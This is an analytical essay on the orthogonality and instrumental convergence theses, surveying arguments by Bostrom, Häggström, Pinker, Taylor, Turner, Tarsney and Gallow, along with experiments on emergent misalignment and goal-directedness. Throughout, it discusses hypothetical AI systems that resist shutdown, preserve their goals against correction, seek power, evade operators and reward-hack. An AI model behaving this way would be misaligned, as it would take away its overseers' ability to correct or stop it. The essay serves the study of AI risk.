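The orthogonality thesis is easier to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate action, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on this view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

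*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values. But realism doesn't imply that an AI that recognizes moral truths will be motivated to act on them. The objection therefore also needs *motivational internalism*, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as a necessary link between sincerely judging an action wrong and having at least some motivation not to do it.

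Even this ordinary kind of internalism doesn't guarantee good goals, because a minimal motivation to spare people could lose to a much stronger one to make paperclips. A system might also predict perfectly what humans will call wrong and not care. If that counts as making a moral judgement, internalism is false. An internalist can reply that the system hasn't sincerely made a moral judgement, because it isn't moved, but this doesn't change how the system behaves. Dung likewise argues that people who infer good goals from realism and internalism misunderstand what internalism implies.

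In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) lists three claims that the objection would need: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and anyone who learns it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together a 12.5% chance. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out. He admits that if it is true, a superintelligent system could not keep a goal like maximising paperclips, so his own reasoning is slightly circular when it takes such stable goals for granted.

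The comparison with mathematics doesn't help the objector. A superintelligence would surely learn mathematics, because a system that gets its mathematics wrong will build bridges that fall down. But a paperclip maximiser could ignore morality without making false predictions or failing in its plans. *Against Coercion* also points out that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them. So an AI system might know that it was doing wrong and do it anyway, as people often do.

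A moral AI might not be safe for humans either. Häggström describes a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) where Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace everyone with something better at it. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans kept the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe was used to produce pleasure. *Against Coercion* describes a less alarming version of the same problem, in which an AI follows objective morality whether or not its designers want it to. The objection provides safety only if the true morality also lets people live and keep a reasonable amount of control.

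### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection, about the meaning of "intelligence". The argument for existential risk, as they summarise it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each.

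In the first, "intelligence" means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons, so a superhuman intellect should be able to as well. In the second, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A superhuman Go program has a lot of this ability, but nobody fears it, because it has no information about anything outside the board.

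To become dangerous, the Go program would have to think about more than Go. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think these things couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They say it seems arbitrary to assume it could have one kind of thought but not the other.

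There is a fairly good answer to this. The program can discover that its power supply matters because losing power means losing games, and it already searches for whatever helps it win. To judge whether winning is worthwhile, it would need some other standard, and nothing guarantees that it has one. Häggström illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. Since it still has the old goal, it compares the two by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will usually keep the old one. He therefore thinks that both premises need only instrumental intelligence.

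He agrees that a superintelligence could entertain the moral thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list. Whether it would accept them depends on what they mean. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that doing so leads to fewer wins at Go, the program will conclude that this is false. If it means that the killing reduces the world's pleasure minus its suffering, the program may agree and carry on playing. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, makes the same point. The commenter, who identifies as very much a moral realist, asks why knowing that paperclips were morally wrong would make the system behave differently.

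Another commenter offered a version of AIXI as a counterexample, since it is plainly superintelligent and never questions its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, as Müller and Cannon had said in their paper. That is correct, but it doesn't help their argument much. If an agent can plan superbly without being able to reflect on its goals, then the kind of intelligence that makes a system hard to control doesn't require reflection.

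Müller and Cannon are more convincing when they say that humans do revise their goals. Häggström's explanation is that people don't know clearly what their final goals are, so they try out one goal after another and are easily swayed by the people and culture around them. An AI system might be like that too, and then reflection could change its goals a great deal.

Reflection wouldn't necessarily improve an AI's goal. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is. There could also be a limited number of endpoints, in which case designers would have to start their system on a path to a good one. According to Yudkowsky's page, which includes a caution that he may be misquoted, the alignment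 researcher Paul Christiano gave some weight to a gloomier possibility, though he didn't think it the most likely. Only certain goals may be able to survive reflection in powerful systems, and human-friendly ones may not be among them. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, but the outlook for safety would be worse than if it were true.

### How Pinker uses the same premise

Like some people who worry about AI, Pinker separates intelligence from goals, but he uses the separation to argue that they are mistaken. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, but "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He argues that the human appetite for dominance came from evolution, so even superhumanly intelligent robots would have no particular reason to enslave anyone.

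Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. If intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants, then a system's brilliance is no reason to expect it to be either power-hungry or kind. Pinker uses this point against stories about robots that lust for power, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it against people who expect a superintelligence to be good automatically. Both sides need further premises to conclude anything more.

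Pinker must assume that a system will seek power only if someone builds in a desire for power, which believers in instrumental convergence deny. He must also assume that designers can give their system the goals they intend, or at least harmless ones. The separability of intelligence and goals doesn't establish that they can, since it implies only that an intelligent system with such goals is possible.

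People who expect a catastrophe need instrumental convergence to be true and strong enough to lead to serious conflict with humans, and they need a reason to think designers will fail to give the system a goal that avoids such conflict. Without that reason, they have shown only that designers could fail. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reasonably concludes only that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, people shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that the agent they have built won't.

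Later in the essay, Pinker seems to bring goals back into intelligence. He considers an AI that turns everything into paperclips because someone told it to make some, and says that no brilliant system would misunderstand its instructions so badly. He writes that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", and so is working out what a speaker means.

But a system can only balance the goals it has. If it cares only about paperclips, it has no goal of human survival to weigh against them. It could also understand exactly what its owner meant and still not care, just as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly. Pinker's point is much stronger for a system whose final goal is to do what people mean. More intelligence would then make it better at following their intentions, and many of the old stories about literal-minded genies would no longer be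 relevant. Separability doesn't settle whether developers can reliably train a system to have that goal.

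## What goals trained systems are likely to have

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, but an argument that AI will cause catastrophe depends on which ones are likely. A possible outcome can be too unlikely to plan for, such as a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row.

People on both sides confuse claims about which goals are possible with claims about which are likely, partly because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. He seems to mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but it's easy to read him as claiming that a very intelligent system is about as likely to have one goal as another, which his arguments don't support. On the other side, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes Aaronson, who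 rejects the "practical version" of the thesis because he thinks anyone who accepts it can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. This objection only counts against a claim about what usually happens.

People often argue that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad goal, because there are vastly many possible goals and very few of them leave room for people. That would follow if developers picked a goal at random, but they train their systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful.

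In a more careful version of the argument, developers aim at a good goal and narrowly miss. Suppose a goal has to be right in 100 respects, and training has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The danger in the other 63% of cases depends on how much each mistake matters, and Thorstad's example of a system that slightly overvalues green tea suggests that many wouldn't matter at all. The probability of a dangerous goal therefore depends on which mistakes training tends to produce.

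### Learning values along with skills

Pinker's claim that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals is more plausible if training supplies those goals. He mentions an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. An operator who saw this in a simulation would reject the system and keep one that handled both the water level and the town's safety. If most useful work involves many considerations, developers who select for usefulness will also select for systems that take them into account, so a single-minded product is unlikely. This doesn't show that the system would care about the town for its own sake, since a system that cared only about passing the operator's tests would do equally well in the simulation.

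Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes in more detail how language models get their values. The models learn to continue text written by people, and people rarely write approvingly about murder. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will most likely continue with something like "morally wrong". If asked to design the best possible paperclip factory, it won't propose human bodies as raw material, because almost nothing in its training text connects factory planning with that idea. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, which learn knowledge and values from the same sentences.

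Heylighen also argues that a system with a single fixed goal could never be very intelligent. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. That is too many to examine, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent agent therefore needs a way to decide what to ignore. He thinks living things do this with a large and somewhat inconsistent collection of values.

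Chess engines are a problem for Heylighen's argument. They pursue a single goal and play very well because they have good shortcuts for finding promising moves, and these shortcuts contain nothing about human welfare. Heylighen could reply that such shortcuts work only in a narrow domain, but he doesn't show that general shortcuts must include humane values.

Heylighen is more convincing about language models. But the text they learn from includes the words of villains and fraudsters, and a model that predicts text well can continue those too. The voice it uses by default depends heavily on later training. Heylighen accepts that rewarding a model too strongly for one measure would encourage it to look for loopholes. He also cites evidence that models that reason better tend to reason better about morality, though he says this doesn't guarantee that they will choose the moral option.

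### Values that change as an agent learns

Jessica Taylor defends an intermediate view in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects the idea that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases, which she calls the diagonality thesis. She also rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which she interprets roughly as follows:

complexity of an agent ≈ complexity of its intelligence + complexity of its goal + a constant

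On this view, a goal is harder to combine with high intelligence only to the extent that the goal itself is complex. Taylor thinks that some goals fit with high intelligence much better than others, and that an agent's values tend to change as it gets smarter, though not all agents end up with the same values. Taylor calls this relationship "oblique" because values are neither parallel to intelligence nor at right angles to it.

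One of her arguments is about consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with and less money. An agent with limited intelligence can't check all of its preferences for loops like this, but a more intelligent one can find them and has a reason to remove them, so its preferences change.

An agent's goals are expressed in concepts that may not carry over when its picture of the world changes. "Paperclip", for example, is a useful category for someone who buys office supplies, but it has no obvious place in fundamental physics. A system whose picture of the world changes has to decide what its old goal now refers to, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this. People face a similar problem when they learn physics and begin to wonder whether free will is real.

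She also points out that beliefs and values can be hard to separate. Suppose one walker thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and values an umbrella at 6 if it rains and a sun hat at 4 if it doesn't. The umbrella's expected value is then 3 and the hat's is 2. A second walker thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds but values everything that happens in the rain half as much as the first does, so his umbrella's expected value is 2 and his hat's is 1.33. The two always make the same choice, because the second walker's higher odds of rain exactly cancel his lower valuation of it. If an agent's behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and values, and its beliefs change as it becomes more intelligent, it is hard to identify a part of it that is purely "values" and stays fixed. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency.

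She says none of these arguments is rigorous, and none shows how large the changes will be. Removing a loop in a system's preferences might change its goals very little. Her rough guess is that values and intelligence are only about three degrees apart, which would make values almost entirely a product of intelligence. But she adds that it's unclear what question she is answering with that number.

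In a comment on Taylor's essay, Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever, as long as superintelligent systems can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours. This seems right, and obliqueness adds another problem for designers, because a system that starts with the goal they intended might not keep it as it learns.

### Whether competition would remove narrow goals

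*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) argues that an agent that can swap one goal for another needs a lot of computation, because it needs a general model of the world and has to work out a new plan each time. Training an agent to react well for one particular reward takes far less, even if the agent would then be useless for any other. The revised version states that the argument concerns agents that switch goals while running, not whether someone could build an agent for any given goal. Despite its title, the paper therefore doesn't support the idea that capable systems will lack narrow goals because such goals take too much computation.

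An April 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that goals such as maximising paperclips become a disadvantage later, once AI systems are improving themselves and competing with one another. To keep its goal, a paperclip maximiser would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip each time its understanding of the world changed radically. It would have to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it had acquired this goal by accident. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that made it more adaptable but weakened the goal. A rival that only wanted to become more intelligent would have none of these constraints, and would tend to win.

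The essay, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, therefore predicts that goals will drift towards "More Intelligence". It cites humans as partial evidence. Humans evolved an urge to explore the next valley and compete for status, and their descendants built particle colliders and space rockets. But the essay also acknowledges that people still like sugar, so some narrow drives have persisted despite a great deal of thinking.

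A paperclip maximiser could also value intelligence as a means to more paperclips, and invest in it as heavily as any rival. Its main handicap would then be the effort of remembering what a paperclip is and sticking to its goal, which seems small. According to the essay, though, even a small handicap might be decisive in a long enough contest.

The contest might end too soon, though, if a system with a foolish goal gained so much power that it had no competitors left. The essay calls this the crux, and replies that keeping power would itself require ever more intelligence. Perhaps it would, but the system could use that intelligence to pursue the same foolish goal, such as making paperclips. One commenter also doubts that competition always favours intelligence, since ants do very well and huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might beat a few brilliant ones.

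For the next few years, companies and their customers will do most of the selecting, and they may prefer obedient systems to ambitious ones. The selection argument applies mainly after people have lost that power. Even then, it gives no reason to expect safety, because a system devoted to becoming more intelligent need not care whether humans survive. The essay rejects the idea that intelligence leads to kindness.

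### Two ways for training to miss

Training can produce an unintended goal because developers rewarded the wrong thing, or because the system learned the wrong thing from a good reward.

*Reward misspecification* occurs when the reward measures something other than what the designers want. Yudkowsky gave an example, which Heylighen repeats, in response to a proposal for an AI that maximises human happiness. If the system measured happiness by counting smiling faces, it could get the highest score by filling the universe with microscopic smileys. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system exploits such a gap between the measure and the aim.

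*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is accurate. The system learns a goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one, but leads to different behaviour in new conditions. Human evolution is a familiar analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, which produced, among other things, a desire for sex. For most of history, that desire reliably led to children. With modern contraception, people can satisfy it without having children.

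Designers might find a misspecified reward by studying it or by noticing high scores for bad work. They can't find misgeneralisation this way, because the scores are correct and the system behaves in training as they wanted. They would need to test the system in conditions where the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different actions, or look for the learned goal inside the system.

### Knowing what people want

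Language models already understand a great deal about instructions and morality, so developers don't need to teach them the concept of fairness from scratch before rewarding fair behaviour.

A model might know what its developers wanted and still pursue other goals, just as people who have studied biology know what evolution selected them for and mostly ignore it.

Further training on narrow material can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) attributes the original finding to Betley and colleagues, who trained models on material such as insecure computer code. In the paper's own experiment, training the language model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty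 from 56.3% to 46.2%.

They then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and strengthened it in the misaligned one. The honesty score rose to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both higher than the original model's. So the further training had changed how much the model acted on what it had learned about honesty, without erasing that knowledge or moving it elsewhere in the network. The same treatment cut the share of misaligned answers only to about 21% to 24%, so a lack of honesty was not the whole problem.

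A model that gives nasty answers may have learned to play a character rather than acquired a nasty final goal. The first explanation is closer to the claim in the title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The difference may not matter much to people affected by the model's actions, but a character that comes and goes is less likely to carry out a long plan.

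Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both very large, with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to become more severely misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), which is worrying if the trend continues, because companies keep building larger models. But the models usually learned their narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

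Size can't be the whole explanation, given the result for Llama-3.3-70B. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found the effect in all four of its models, with each of three sets of harmful training data. The four were pre-trained on different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material on aligned AI. The model trained on that mixture behaved better than most at first, but was no more resistant to the later harmful training. This is a problem for Heylighen's account because, although good text may well give a model good values, a modest amount of harmful training overrode them in these experiments.

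The effect may also be less stable than it appears. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misaligned and then seemed to realign them almost at once with a handful of good examples. Most of this recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. After correcting for length, the researchers could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They suspect that some reported misalignment reflects superficial features of the data and the tests more than a lasting change inside the model.

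Some evidence suggests that designers might be able to foresee misalignment caused by narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow training, helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

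Fixes for misalignment are less reliable than they look. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three remedies in practical use. All three reduced the misalignment, but what remained appeared only after certain cues, some of which were innocent prompts. A developer whose tests left out those cues could wrongly conclude that the misalignment was gone.

The researchers supplied the harmful examples on purpose, so these experiments don't show that ordinary training produces bad goals. Most of the experiments also used models with downloadable weights, which leaves some doubt about whether the results apply to the leading companies' own systems. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a model will behave well *because* it understands morality. Developers have to establish separately that it acts on that understanding and will keep doing so after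 the next round of training.

### How hard models try

A system with a bad goal is more dangerous if it pursues the goal with everything it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given:

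goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full ability − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 if it does no better than chance. For example, if random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high and the model's full abilities would produce one of 18 centimetres, a model that builds one of 17 centimetres scores 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A weak model can therefore do a task badly and still score 1, if it uses its full abilities.

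The hard part is knowing what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could break into smaller ones, all involving simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so a careful model would measure several times and take the average. They first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when it had nothing else to do. They then used those results to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured just as carefully, and compared them with the towers it did build.

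They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. In a further test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

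This doesn't look much like the tireless optimiser in the paperclip story. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly general trait that some models have more of than others. The eight models are now old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these kept making up the results of their actions. Current agents can carry out much longer tasks, so the scores are more useful as a baseline than as a description of AI in late 2026.

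The experiment measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, which limits what it can show about the argument for catastrophe. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their answers short or finishing quickly. A model that stopped measuring too soon may have had little drive towards any goal, or it may have been pursuing one of those other aims efficiently.

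Low scores for goal-directedness are unlikely to last, because customers don't want an agent that knows it should check its work but doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that developers could train models to score higher on their measure, and that developers have plenty of incentives to make models more goal-directed without it.

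## Why many different goals call for the same subgoals

Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can still guess some of what it will do. An airport passenger will look after their passport whether they are going to a wedding or a funeral. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show a few "basic drives" whatever their designers had built them to do. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012, arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same few subgoals because these are useful for many final goals.

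### The informal argument

Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so while it has that goal it has a reason to stay on, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney cites Russell's 2019 book for this point and adds that the same is true of making paperclips.

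An agent has a similar reason to protect its final goal. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Better reasoning and more information help an agent choose between plans, better technology lets it get more out of the same materials, and energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any project. Bostrom lists five such subgoals: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology and resources. Later writers group most of them under *power*, an agent's ability to bring about whichever of many different outcomes it turns out to want.

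The argument doesn't depend on machines having an evolved appetite for survival, which Pinker says they lack. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and Bostrom objects that the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, but people do it because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want. An AI system might likewise resist shutdown because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals.

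Bostrom allows for many exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a goal if storing that part would use more resources than it is likely to be worth. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. Some agents stop needing intelligence, as when a sea squirt larva fixes itself to a rock for life and digests part of its own brain. A software agent may let one copy of itself be destroyed if another copy will pursue the same goal, so Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival.

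An agent with a modest goal may still have a use for more resources after it seems to have met that goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but an agent that maximised expected utility would carry on as long as checking had no downside and it had no better option. That condition is demanding, and Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find resources worth pursuing if they are hard to get or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

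### A worked example

A small example shows when the argument works. Suppose an agent can stop, which leads to outcome A, or continue, which lets it choose among outcomes B, C and D. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we represent it by drawing a separate random utility for each outcome, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Continuing is better unless A has the highest utility of the four outcomes. Each is equally likely to rank highest, so continuing is better with probability 3/4. If the agent can choose among n outcomes by continuing, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99/100 when n is 99. Two changes to the example remove this advantage.

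| If the agent stops | If it continues | Probability that continuing is better |
|---|---|---|
| It gets A | It chooses among B, C and D | 3/4 |
| It gets A | It chooses among 99 other outcomes | 99/100 |
| It gets A | Chance picks equally among B, C and D | 1/2 |
| It chooses between A and B | It chooses between C and D | 1/2 |

In the third case, continuing is worth the average of three random utilities, which is as likely to be below A's utility as above it. Having more possible outcomes helps the agent only if it can choose between them. In the fourth case, the agent has two outcomes to choose from either way. The best of the four is equally likely to be in either pair, so we can't predict from this example what the agent will do.

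The second case also assumes that the 99 outcomes are 99 separate chances of finding something the agent likes. If they differed only in details it didn't care about, they would all have the same utility, and the probability would fall from 99/100 to 1/2.

### Comparing a goal with its permutations

There is no particular reason to think that AI systems' goals follow a uniform distribution. Alexander Turner and colleagues avoided that assumption in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad explains in detail. In the simplest case, they compare any assignment of rewards with its permutations, the assignments made by shuffling the same rewards among the outcomes.

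Suppose an agent values A at 10, B at 3, C at 2 and D at 1, so it prefers to stop. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes. A gets the 10 in 6 of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18, so 18 of the 24 possible agents prefer to continue. The same is true for any four different numbers.

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. One option is at least as large as another if its possible futures contain a *copy* of the other's, meaning that swapping the labels on some pairs of states would turn every future available under the second option into one available under the first. In the worked example, the futures in which the agent continues contain a copy of the one in which it stops, because A can swap labels with B. Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many permutations then favour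 the larger option as the smaller one, provided that the agent has no third way of reaching the states in question.

They also defined the power of a state s as the reward that an agent could expect from it, averaged over the goals the agent might have:

power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the total reward, starting with R(s), if the agent acts as well as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction at the front turns their total into an average per step. If the agent in the worked example stays in whichever outcome it reaches, its power is 1/2 when it can only go to A (the average of one random number) and 3/4 when it can choose among B, C and D (the average of the highest of three).

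Shutdown is an extreme case because the agent stays in a single state forever. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two further states or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can't stay in one of its states. At least as many permutations favour going right as going left, and at least as many favour going left as shutting down. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents which maximise their average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured, but didn't prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

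### Which positions give an agent more power

Tarsney uses a more general model, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices with chance events between them and maximises expected utility. He assumes very little about the process that generates the agent's utilities. It must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any pattern of utilities, and must have no chance of producing an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

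A preference for one kind of position over another can then be convergent in three ways:

- *Weakly convergent*: such an agent is at least as likely to choose the first kind of position as the second.
- *Strictly convergent*: it is more likely to choose the first.
- *Absolutely convergent*: it chooses the first with probability 1.

Each statement has to hold for every process that meets his conditions.

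Tarsney measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If a stronger position offers every lottery that a weaker one does and some more, the preference for it is strictly convergent, because the extra lotteries can't hurt and might help. The preference is absolutely convergent if the stronger position extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can take any lottery the weaker one offers and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Since the agent must like some outcome better than another, it can then improve on the best lottery that the weaker position offers. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

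This gives some support to several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. If more money or energy helps with every possible aim, it extends an agent's range in every direction, although Tarsney says this requires a lot of idealisation.

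Real options rarely include everything that their alternatives do. Tarsney therefore also tries relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues did, but the results are weaker. Suppose one option gives a 1/2 chance of outcome X, 1/3 of Y and 1/6 of Z. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with these chances of X, Y and Z:

- 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6
- 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6

If X and Y swap labels, the second option contains the first and adds another lottery. But an agent will take the first option if it prefers X to Y, and the second if it prefers Y. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't help predict the agent's choice. Tarsney can again show that the agent is more likely to choose the larger option if the smaller one lies strictly inside it after relabelling.

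He then proves that no definition of power can both rank all positions and predict which ones these agents are more likely to choose. With four outcomes, the proof compares these two positions:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance.
- It can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might give three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the fourth, but only 5/6 by raising the chance of an outcome it likes. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome 1 and the others 0. It gets 1/2 by raising the chance of its favourite, but only 1/3 by ruling out one of the others. One possible source of goals produces almost only agents of the first kind, and another almost only agents of the second. Without knowing the source, we can't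 say which position an agent is more likely to choose. If the utilities come from separate uniform draws, as in the worked example, an agent is equally likely to choose either position.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can offer an agent more, whether it is easy or hard to please. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. If AI agents instead live in a world of many competing powers, as people do, he thinks the convergence result may be of fairly little use for predicting their behaviour. So the thesis is most useful for predicting the behaviour of the systems that people would find hardest to stop,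 but it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

### How weak the bias can be

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts by separating two claims that Bostrom's thesis treats as one. Resources may be useful for an agent to *have* even if it isn't rational for the agent to *pursue* them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the delivery.

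Downsides to continuing can make a large difference in the worked example. Suppose continuing lowers the agent's utility by 0.25, perhaps because it has to evade its operators. The probability that continuing is better then drops from 75% to about 50% with three further outcomes, and from 99% to 74% with 99 further outcomes. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the goals that are supposed to be unknown. Gallow's answer seems too quick, because greater ability should at least reduce the risk of failure, whatever the agent wants.

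Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. In a single decision between any two acts, the agent is just as likely to prefer one as the other. The example that gave the figure of 3/4 involves a second choice, so the agent has four complete plans: stop, continue and take B, continue and take C, or continue and take D. It is equally likely to prefer any one of them to any other. Continuing is the better first step in three cases out of four only because three of the four plans begin with it.

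Gallow finds three biases in what such an agent chooses. He uses "bias" to mean only that the agent, choosing among n acts, has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular act.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, have E for certain, or let chance pick equally among B, C and D. If its utilities are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the gamble is the best option about 28% of the time, and A and E are each best about 36% of the time. The gamble's value is an average of three utilities, which tends to fall in the middle and so is less likely to be the highest. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent might be unable to predict what it would do after improving its mind, and then this bias would count against the improvement.

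An agent is also biased towards keeping its desires, at least in many simple decisions. If it changes them, it may later choose something it wouldn't choose now. Sometimes this makes no difference, and sometimes it leads to an outcome that the agent now likes less. In a comment on his paper, Gallow points out that this isn't a bias towards survival, since an agent that dies hasn't changed its desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to take the means to it. But Gallow's calculation only requires that the agent, before making the change, can use its current goal to compare the futures with and without it.

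The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, as in the worked example. An earlier draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With 100 prizes, only one plan takes the first prize and the other 99 start by waiting, so the agent will very probably wait.

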